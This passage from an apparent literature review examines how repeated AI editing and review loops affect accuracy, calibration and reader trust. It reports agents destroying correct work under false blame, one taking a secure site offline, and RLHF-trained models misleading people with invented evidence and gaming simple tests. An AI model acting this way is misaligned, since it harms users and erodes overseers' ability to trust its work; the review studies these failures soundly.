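Blind feedback lowered the score in all six cases, though both arithmetic losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. On question answering, Gemini's blind feedback lowered the score about as much as a request to revise with no feedback, so the feedback may have added no further harm.

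Whether informed feedback helped depended on the judge. Claude Haiku's reports helped on all three tasks, and two repeats gave gains each time. Gemini's reports on arithmetic led the model to fix 23 solutions and break 29. Gemini could see the problems being solved, but only about a fifth of its complaints were correct. A judge needs the source and must use it well enough that most of what it reports is true.

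On arithmetic, even the blind judges did far less harm than the bare request, partly because the loop revised a solution only if the judge found a fault in it, whereas the bare request sent all 300 back for revision. The automatic check sent back only wrong answers, and the model broke no correct ones on question answering or arithmetic. The check produced smaller gains than Claude Haiku on those two tasks because it reported only that an answer was wrong, while Claude Haiku could describe the fault.

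The models doing the revising were small, and larger ones may well introduce fewer errors. None of the three tasks involved polishing prose that had to stay faithful to a source. But unlike most studies of editing loops, this one used programs and answer keys to check revisions on the instruction-following and arithmetic tasks, so a judge's taste could not inflate those results.

### People and models revising the same answers

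Doubts about self-correction date back at least to 2023, when *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. That left open whether a second look helps anyone who has no new information.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five models the same three tasks and instructions. Each answered once, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or change it. The tasks were to guess a film review's rating from 1 to 10, choose which of four explanations lay behind an answer to a maths problem, and answer open questions about the order and timing of events.

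Their main measure, reflection gain, is the relative change in performance:

reflection gain = (second score − first score) / |first score| × 100%.

Performance on the film ratings is based on average squared error, so a positive gain means a smaller error. The table shows the results when each model or person revised an answer.

| Reviser | Film ratings | Maths explanations | Questions about time |
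|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
| People, on average | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |

People improved on every task, and no model did. Part of the difference on film ratings is that people started with larger errors and had more room to improve. But on the maths task, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at 83% correct, and people rose to 88% while Claude fell to 81.5%.

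The researchers also expressed the change in bits. They ran each model ten times and compared the share of correct answers before revision, *p*₁, with the share after it, *p*₂:

Δ*I* = log₂ *p*₂ − log₂ *p*₁.

If a model gave the right answer in eight runs out of ten before revision and four afterwards, Δ*I* would be −1 bit. Tao and colleagues used a version based on squared error for the ratings. Δ*I* was close to zero on the maths task and clearly negative on the ratings. They acknowledge that this is the same evidence as the accuracy and error scores, expressed on a different scale.

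The researchers compared revising with answering again from scratch to see whether the earlier answer helped. On the maths task, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. The researchers report no case in which revising was significantly better, but their detailed results contain one. On the questions about time, Claude's accuracy was 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when starting again.

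Their explanation is that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without outside information, but this is incomplete, because the people had none either. Both the models and the people still had the question, and on a second look it's possible to notice something missed the first time. The results are better evidence that these models made poor use of a second look than that a second look is useless in principle.

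### Telling a model only that it is wrong

Revision requires noticing an error and then correcting it. On the maths task, the models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect their errors to some extent. On the film ratings, they changed inaccurate answers at nearly the same rate as accurate ones.

Tao and colleagues then did the first step for the models by telling them whether each maths answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one. All five models did better than when revising alone, by 1.1 to 7.4 points, but most were still poor at finding the right answer. Ruling out the rejected option and guessing among the other three would correct 33% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its errors and Claude 37%, but GPT-4o only matched guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama corrected about 17%.

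The signal was more reliable at protecting correct answers: the models kept 97 to 99.9% of them. Llama changed only about 0.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so fixing just 17% of its wrong answers raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 81.6%. In an editing loop, confirming which statements are right may be as useful as reporting errors.

The study has several limits. Two of the tasks have a fixed set of possible answers, and none involves editing a document. The people were crowd workers without special expertise. The instructions asked revisers to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged changes. On the film ratings, instructions to change an answer only after finding a specific error led to far fewer revisions and a smaller loss. The five main models are old. Two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on the maths task, which suggests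 that the problem persists in newer models, at least on that task.

### Correct work under false accusation

Reviewers sometimes blame the wrong thing. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. In each of 365 tasks, the work was correct and the agent could find records explaining why it had been done that way, but the facts that would disprove the accusation were on a system the agent could not reach. The safe response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

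In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections. It removed the setting anyway and took the secure site offline. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the work was correct at the start, so *c* was 1 and no change could make it more correct.

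A reviser can know that a comment is wrong and still act on it. In about 59% of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first found and cited the evidence for its work. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and made the change without using the evidence.

Mao and colleagues conclude that agents protect work they have just completed less well than earlier work that has saved records. Their results are mixed. Agents used the available evidence less on fresh work, but average damage was slightly lower because the four weakest models damaged fresh work much less.

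When two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, were told to present new, checkable evidence before undoing any verified work, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. However, every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have had a perfect score. The test can't show how many justified corrections the instruction would block.

### Vague and specific requests

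People often ask a model to "improve" a text without saying what is wrong with it. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) compared vague requests to improve work, make it better or refine it with requests that named a goal, such as making an idea more practical, making code faster or explaining each step of a proof in more detail. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5, over 12 turns on 50 tasks in each of three areas (scientific ideas, coding and advanced mathematics).

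Specific requests usually moved the work in the intended direction. Asking for more practical ideas made them more feasible, while asking for more surprising ones made them more original at first but less feasible over time. A Gemini model scored the ideas, so the usual doubts about model judges apply.

The coding results are more reliable because they come from running tests. The stronger models did best on the first turn, with Claude passing up to 90% of the tests, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. When requests were vague, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Pass rates also fell quickly when the request had a specific goal, as in the runs that asked for faster code, where Claude had reached 90%.

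The study's design explains part of this collapse. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous output and the latest request, not the original task. Without the task, a model can easily remove code needed to pass the tests. The study is therefore a good test of editing without the source, but it probably exaggerates the collapse that would occur in an ordinary chat, where the first request stays in the model's context.

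In mathematics, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 turns, and to about 82% when each request was to explain the steps in more detail. The 82% figure is hard to believe, because it would put a small model ahead of Claude's 76% on very difficult problems. A Gemini model graded the answers with access to the correct solution and all 12 versions, and long explanations may have made its grading more lenient. Still, asking for more detail can prompt a model to redo its reasoning, while asking it to "refine" mostly leaves the reasoning unchanged.

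### Feedback from tests and tools

Models revise much better when feedback is specific and correct. *RefineBench* (2025) compares self-refinement with guided refinement on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models gained little from five turns of self-refinement, but most improved significantly when feedback told them what to fix. Models trained to reason at length also had trouble revising on their own, because they kept returning to aspects they had already addressed.

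The clearest recent success in repairing texts through feedback is in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count, required words in set positions or a ban on certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. By the end, 99.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's texts met every rule, compared with 99.0% for Claude Opus 5, 92.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model.

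These figures include first drafts that already met the rules, so they do not measure repair alone. A separate comparison isolates revision by giving different models the same drafts. When Qwen3 14B revised its own drafts to reach an exact length, it succeeded in 15.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, succeeded in 84.6% with the same drafts and feedback. Accurate comments therefore do not guarantee a successful revision, and a model's size is a poor guide to how well it will handle them.

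The rules almost entirely concern form rather than meaning. A model can cut a paragraph to exactly 100 words by deleting "may" or a sentence about patients who dropped out, and the program would pass the result unless those words were on its list of required phrases. The near-perfect scores show that the best models can now follow accurate comments over several rounds. A loop would need an equally accurate check on fidelity to improve a report in the same way.

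Between 79% and 90% of the unsuccessful runs, depending on the kind of rule, contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. Jiang and colleagues tried removing the earlier drafts and comments from the conversation once a model had started repeating itself. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft 42 percentage points more often, but its eventual success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%.

Agents built on small models show a similar pattern when they use software tools. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six models tested became more likely to issue a command again after seeing it fail. They reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the conversation, whatever the error message contained. An editing model might likewise repeat a rejected sentence after seeing it quoted in a comment, though the experiment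 did not test prose.

### Training models to correct themselves

Models can also correct some errors without an outside check. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted mistakes in the reasoning of openly available models and let them continue. The models often recovered within the same answer, sometimes by pointing out the mistake and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it. Models without special training in long reasoning did this too.

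Training can strengthen a model's ability to correct itself. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews methods such as SCoRe, which rewards a model for good results over several attempts. It credits this kind of reinforcement learning, rather than training on examples of good corrections, with making self-correction usable. These methods still depend on outside information, because the rewards during training require a check of whether the answer is right. Such a check is easier to arrange for mathematics and code than for the faithfulness of a long report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) finds that agents are unreliable at revising research reports after comments from a user.

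A model that corrects itself while writing also leaves fewer errors for a later round to repair. In Tao and colleagues' maths task, 96.8% of GPT-5-mini's initial answers were correct. A second pass that fixed half of the errors would still lower accuracy if it made more than 1.7% of the correct answers wrong.

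## How repeated editing raises the confidence of models and readers

People who run an editing loop usually rely on signs of confidence to decide when the text is good enough. The model may output a confidence of 95%, several reviewers may have approved the draft, or the latest version may read as if its writer knows the subject. These signs can grow stronger from round to round while the errors remain.

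### Measuring a model's confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that each cover 10 percentage points, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If bin *B*ₖ holds |*B*ₖ| of the *N* answers, then

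ECE = Σ (|*B*ₖ|/*N*) × |accuracy(*B*ₖ) − confidence(*B*ₖ)|.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It is 95% confident in ten answers, of which seven are right, and 65% confident in the other ten, of which six are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. The model then reviews its work for several rounds and keeps every answer, but ends up 95% confident in all of them. Its accuracy is still 13 out of 20, or 65%, so the ECE has doubled to 0.30.

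Both underconfidence and overconfidence raise ECE, so a rising ECE does not by itself show overconfidence. ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence helps to find the errors. If a model gave every one of these answers 65% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone pick out the seven wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, AUROC falls from 0.55 to 0.5.

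### Confidence over five rounds of revision

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked calibration while two small models revised their answers to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models were Llama 2 7B and an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. In each round, the model criticised its own answer and answered again with the criticism in its prompt. The researchers derived its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

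Both models became more overconfident between the first round and the fifth. In the first round, Llama 2's accuracy broadly rose with its confidence, but its most confident answers were already right less often than its confidence implied. By the fifth round, the gap between confidence and accuracy had widened. The DeepSeek model's most confident answers also became less accurate over the same period. A loop that stopped as soon as the model was confident would therefore let through more errors in later rounds.

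The gap between confidence and accuracy grew partly because accuracy fell. With the simplest prompts, Llama 2 gave fewer right answers as the rounds went on. Its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. These are very bad scores, because a model can be overconfident by 0.7 only if at most 30% of its answers are right, and guessing among four options gets 25%. Larger models that answer most of these questions correctly can't be nearly as overconfident, so the effect is probably smaller for them.

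*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that whether confidence rose or fell with repeated review depended on the model. Four models answered questions and stated their confidence, then re-examined the question, their reasoning and their confidence for five rounds, with all earlier results in the prompt. Llama became less confident on every set of questions, while Qwen became more confident. Two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length mostly stayed steady.

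On average, calibration got slightly better on maths problems and worse on factual questions, and accuracy did not noticeably improve on either. On one set of factual questions, for example, self-criticism raised the expected calibration error of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.195 to 0.238, while its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.4%.

The two studies' results may differ partly because Huang and colleagues asked models to improve their answers, whereas Zong and colleagues asked them to get their confidence right. The probability computed inside a model can also change differently from the confidence it states. Still, it is discouraging that a prompt written to improve calibration made calibration worse on factual questions. Both studies tested repeated revision only on short answers. The closest evidence for longer text is the self-bias that grew over ten rounds of translation.

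### Correcting a model's confidence

Overconfidence is partly fixable. A common method, temperature scaling, changes how a model's raw scores turn into probabilities. If option *y* has score *z*ᵧ, its probability is

*p*(*y*) = exp(*z*ᵧ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ᵥ/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all the options *v*. With two options that score 2 and 0, the model is 88% confident in the first at *τ* = 1 and 73% confident at *τ* = 2. The preferred option stays the same.

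Huang and colleagues compared applying this correction before the first round of revision, in every round, and once after the last. They recommend correcting in every round in their abstract, but report in their results section that correcting once after the last round gave the lowest ECE. The second claim is more plausible, because each revision shifts the model's confidence and a correction fitted to an earlier round may no longer suit it. But given the contradiction and the small models, it would be wise to test the timing before relying on it.

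Zong and colleagues instead trained Qwen on written critiques in which GPT-4o explained why Qwen's stated confidence was too high or too low. This lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.226 to 0.179 on factual questions that take several steps, but only from 0.609 to 0.588 on difficult maths problems, where its stated confidence remains almost useless.

### What an approval is worth

Many loops never ask for a number and simply count approvals. Suppose that a text has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and that a reviewer objects to 30% of faulty texts and 10% of sound ones. The reviewer therefore approves 70% of faulty texts and 90% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an error after one approval is

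(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14/0.86 ≈ 16%.

The approval has barely changed anything, because this reviewer approves most texts of either kind.

Each independent approval multiplies the odds of an error by 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. The odds start at 1 to 4, and five independent approvals lower them to about 1 to 14, a probability of about 7%.

But suppose the last four reviewers repeat the first one's judgement, as a model might if given the same text and prompt at a low temperature. Once the first approves the text, the others will approve it whether or not it is faulty, so their approvals add no information and the chance stays at 16%. The blind judge passed the reply about the cost of a second storey in three separate runs, but these were in effect a single approval.

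A reviewer who has no way to see an error approves faulty and sound texts equally often, so even the first approval is no evidence that the text is correct. The chance of an error remains 20% after five approvals or a hundred. The 14 mmHg figure in the blood-pressure note is such an error for anyone who lacks the source and doesn't find the number surprising.

An approval also covers only the version the reviewer saw. Suppose each revision has a 5% chance of putting an error into a sound text and never fixes an existing one. The first revision raises the chance of an error from 20% to 24%, and one approval brings it back to just under 20%. After five such rounds, each with an independent approval, the chance is still about 19%. Someone who sees five approvals in a row may feel that the text has passed five tests, but the approvals have done little more than offset the risk added by the edits.

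### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models as reviewers should make their approvals more independent. How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong about the same things. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, measured this with 3,957 questions of the kind that people who oversee AI have to judge, such as whether a claim is true, a plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Claude Sonnet, Gemini and groups of three crowd workers answered the questions, and the researchers used each group's most common answer.

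The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means their errors were unrelated and 1 means they were always wrong on the same questions. The correlation between people and models was 0.41. Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on about a quarter of the questions set aside for testing. Each model was wrong on roughly 35% of them, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about an eighth.

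These correlations can give a rough idea of how much evidence five approvals provide when reviewers are only partly independent. Suppose that with probability *k* all five reviewers repeat a single judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' verdicts is then *k* among faulty texts and also among sound texts.

| Review of the text | Chance that it contains an error |
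|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One approval | 16% |
| Five that repeat the same judgement | 16% |
| Five with a correlation of 0.60 | 14% |
| Five with a correlation of 0.41 | 12% |
| Five independent approvals | 7% |
| Any number by reviewers who cannot see the error | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.60, four extra approvals lower the chance less than one extra independent approval would, since two independent approvals bring it down to 13%. The correlations come from models answering questions, not reviewing edited text, so the two middle figures are only illustrations. Shi and colleagues also chose questions that models found hard, so the overlap partly reflects questions that are difficult for everyone. But difficult errors are also the most likely to survive several rounds of review.

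Agreement among people is also a weak sign that an answer is right. In the same study, agreement within a group of crowd workers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. The stated confidence of Sonnet and Gemini did slightly better, at 0.73 and 0.68 respectively.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by learning what an earlier reviewer thought. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change a model judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Telling judges to ignore earlier findings isn't a complete solution, because this can also remove helpful corrections. In an editing loop, a note that the last reviewer found no problems could have the same effect, and the next approval would look like fresh evidence even though the note may have influenced it.

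### From models to readers

Besides the number of approvals, people who read an edited text notice how fluent it is, how confidently it is worded and how fully it explains things. Edits often change these qualities. In the editing experiments, fluency scores rose and hedges disappeared.

There is little direct evidence on readers who follow one text through several rounds of editing. The main experiments on fluency, assertive wording, preference training, explanation length and AI advice all used single outputs. They can show that a quality raises confidence, and the editing studies can show that revision adds that quality. It is reasonable to infer from both that repeated editing makes readers more confident, but none of these experiments tested it.

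Writers also can't rely on dissatisfaction to alert them to problems, because in the trial about money and happiness, people who used a model heavily were about as satisfied as those who wrote without one.

### Trust after a fluent mistranslation

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how different errors affect trust in a translation system. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages. People rated their trust in the system after reading each translation, and again after seeing a human translation of the same passage.

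Everyone saw the same good translations in the first three places and the last, but the fourth differed by group. One group saw another good translation, the second saw a clumsy one that was closer to the original meaning, and the third saw one that was fluent but wrong. Each person then answered a question about what the translation meant. From the third group, the researchers kept only the people whose answers showed that the translation had misled them.

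Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, but recovered with the next good one. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. People's trust in the misleading translation itself did not fall even after they had seen the human version. It went from 3.00 to 3.11, a difference that could easily be chance.

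One explanation is that readers care much more about fluency than about meaning. They may also not have noticed that the two versions disagreed, but nobody tested whether they had understood the human translation. The clumsy passage was also so hard to follow that half of the people who otherwise answered correctly misunderstood it, so readers had good reason to trust it less. This pilot study had only one example of each kind of error, so it cannot separate these explanations.

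Trusting fluent translations was also a sensible habit on average, since only about 1% of the machine-translated passages from a 2016 competition were both fluent and misleading. The habit becomes more dangerous when an editor has made every version fluent, because readers can no longer use clumsy wording to spot any of the errors.

### Assertive wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. To vary how confident the outputs sounded, they gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. Crowd workers then marked errors in the outputs. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

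The table shows the share of outputs with at least one error. An output is inconsistent if it misrepresents or changes information from the request. For summaries, the request includes the article.

| Style | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd workers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
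| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the crowd workers found the fewest there, despite instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The two groups' ratings were also reversed for inconsistency, the closest measure here to fidelity, even though the crowd workers could see the request.

The exact gaps are uncertain because the researchers used only about 60 outputs per style and were testing their own hypothesis. Cautious texts were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. This explains why they had fewer errors, but not why crowd workers marked more errors in them than in assertive texts.

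Readers' general impression of a text's quality may influence how many errors they mark in it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with an answer to a different one. Crowd workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them, although the facts were as true as before. The reverse could happen with a polished text, if a good first impression made readers less likely to doubt its facts. Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed, and factual errors lowered those ratings much less than a refusal to answer did.

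When models paraphrase, they strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. An edit that removes "may" can add an error and make readers less likely to look for it.

### Models trained to win approval

Developers often train models on human preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes models more accurate or only more convincing.

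In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged which answer was right. They could read the passage and earned more for correct judgements, but had only three minutes. The researchers trained the model in two ways, once with ratings of similar arguments and once with general preferences from a public chatbot site.

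After training, people accepted the model's answers 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first kind of training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. With the first kind, people misjudged 58.5% of answers overall, worse than flipping a coin. They were also more often confident in their wrong judgements.

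The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. Something similar happened in programming, where people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and it learned to write less readable programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. Approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed.

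The models were small, their outputs were single answers rather than successive revisions of a text, and people with more time would surely have caught more errors. But three minutes with a long document is not unusual for someone approving the fifth version of a report, and Wen and colleagues show that readers may miss errors even when they have the source, if they have no time to check it. An editing loop that keeps whichever version a reviewer prefers also selects for approval, though less powerfully than training does.

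### Longer explanations and ready answers

Length has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found that people who read models' default explanations tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A revision that adds detail can therefore look better supported without adding evidence.

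In the same study, when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect how confident the model actually was, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So hedges can help readers if they match the real uncertainty. Readers lose that information if an editor removes every hedge for the sake of style or adds hedges everywhere.

A fluent answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%, while confidence nearly doubled, according to *AI advice made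 people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026).

The effect was similar whether people asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes made people follow the advice less and answer more accurately, but they still suspended judgement far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was deliberately wrong, the experiments cannot show whether AI advice helps or harms on average. They are more informative about cases where a reviewer is the last safeguard. Someone asked to approve a polished paragraph on an unfamiliar subject might do better to reply "I can't tell", but seeing the paragraph may make them less likely to do so.

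### Checking with a model's help

Shi and colleagues also tested how well people judged the same questions with a model's help. In one setup, Sonnet gave them up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In another, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table shows how often groups of three people were right.

| Measure | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's subtasks |
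|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed with a model's help because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. On questions the models got right, people improved by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. On questions the models got wrong, where an independent opinion is most valuable, people were right much less often. A model's help makes the human reviewer's errors more like the model's, so in the approval calculation, a human approval adds less to a model's approval.

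Showing alternatives did little to prevent this. On one set of deception questions, some people chose from a list of answers without seeing which one Sonnet preferred. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of them picked the right one. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on cultural knowledge questions it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed finished answers. People who used Gemini's method also reported more confidence.

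The researchers did not randomly assign people to conditions but recruited them in separate studies, so the groups may have differed. They also classified questions by the answers the models gave on their own. For two of the eight collections, those answers came from versions with web search, which the assistants lacked. The advice a person saw could therefore differ from the answer counted as wrong. However, the drop was similar for two models and two kinds of help. The effect on overall accuracy varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

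Experience with AI may not help people catch its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents on programming tasks. They resolved silent defects, which are faults with no obvious sign, in 27.8% of the relevant tasks in the first round and 51.4% in the second. People who rated themselves as better Python programmers did better, but those who used AI agents more often did not. Because participants worked back and forth with an agent, the study is closer to an editing loop than an experiment on single outputs would be. But each round was a set of tasks, not a revision of earlier work, so the improvement doesn't show that a second review of a text catches what the first one missed.

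Skilled reviewers with full access to the evidence can also miss more with AI help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, had teams try to reproduce published social science results. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors. AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the results.

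What an AI assistant shows people may matter more than whether they have one. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict.

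## Editing procedures that keep a text tied to its source

People who set up an editing loop can make it safer by limiting how much each revision may change, comparing each version with the source, rejecting revisions that fail the comparison, and stopping when no specific fault remains. Researchers have tested all of these measures, but usually only one or two at a time and on short passages.

### Scoring support and preservation separately

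*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that corrects a finished text from evidence. A language model reads the text and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking. A web search finds a short extract for each question. The model then checks the text against one extract at a time. It changes the text only if the two give different answers to the question, and it identifies the words at fault before editing them. The system discards unusually large edits, such as those that change more than 50 characters.

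The researchers scored the result in two ways. Attribution is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, as judged by annotators. Preservation is

intent × max(1 − edit distance/original length, 0),

where intent is 1 if the revision completely keeps the original's purpose and 0 if it doesn't, and edit distance counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Attribution alone would be easy to cheat, because an editor could replace the whole text with a web page and cite that page as evidence. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either one is low.

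The table shows results for a model's answers to factual questions. EFEC is an earlier trained editor, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that looks up evidence and revises its replies.

| System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

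EFEC would have ranked first if attribution were the only measure. It often cut a passage down to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept most of the text, but more than half of its sentences still lacked full support, partly because it tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, preservation was still 88%, so full support doesn't require a large rewrite.

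Editing a text only where the evidence disagrees with it protects what is already correct. RARR made no change to 90% of the answers that already had almost full support. Without the step that looks for disagreement, the system changed a correct statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The new version said the starfish had arrived in ships' ballast water, because an extract named ballast water as a common route for invasive species. Misleading evidence could still cause errors in the full system, which changed the network named for a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows repeats.

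### Marked changes in place of a full rewrite

*RINI* (2026) applies a similar idea to research proposals that present an existing method as new. A model first compares the proposal's claims with the earlier paper and links each judgment to an exact passage. It then suggests at most four replacements, quoting the words that each one replaces. Ordinary software checks that the quoted words occur exactly once in the proposal and that the edits are small enough. If the edits fail these checks, the proposal stays unchanged.

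This procedure repaired 72.2% of 240 proposals that needed correcting. The same model repaired 39.1% when it had the same earlier paper but revised the proposals directly. Across all 360 proposals in the study, annotators found new attribution errors in 29 of the direct revisions and in none of the locally edited ones.

The small edits may not explain all of the local procedure's advantage, because only that procedure included the audit. Also, only one annotator judged each revision. In a smaller check where reviewers saw only the final texts, 24 of 30 locally edited proposals needed no more work, compared with 19 of 30 direct revisions. A procedure limited to four edits also can't repair a fault that runs through a whole document.

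*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a reviser making a local edit can replace a supported clause while fixing the one next to it. If one marked change covers both clauses, a reviewer has to check both.

Instructing a model to stay within the evidence can reduce drift without eliminating it. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 cautious paragraphs with the data behind them and asked for a more polished and compelling version. All 45 revisions drifted from the source by dropping a hedge, adding a superlative or adding an unsupported number. Under rules that tied the text to its evidence, the superlatives disappeared and the number of lost hedges fell from 151 to 40, but 28 of 45 revisions still drifted. The test used only three invented paragraphs, and asking for "compelling" prose invites exaggeration.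 Even so, Jha and colleagues conclude that software around the model will probably have to enforce such rules.

### Small edits that removed almost half the text

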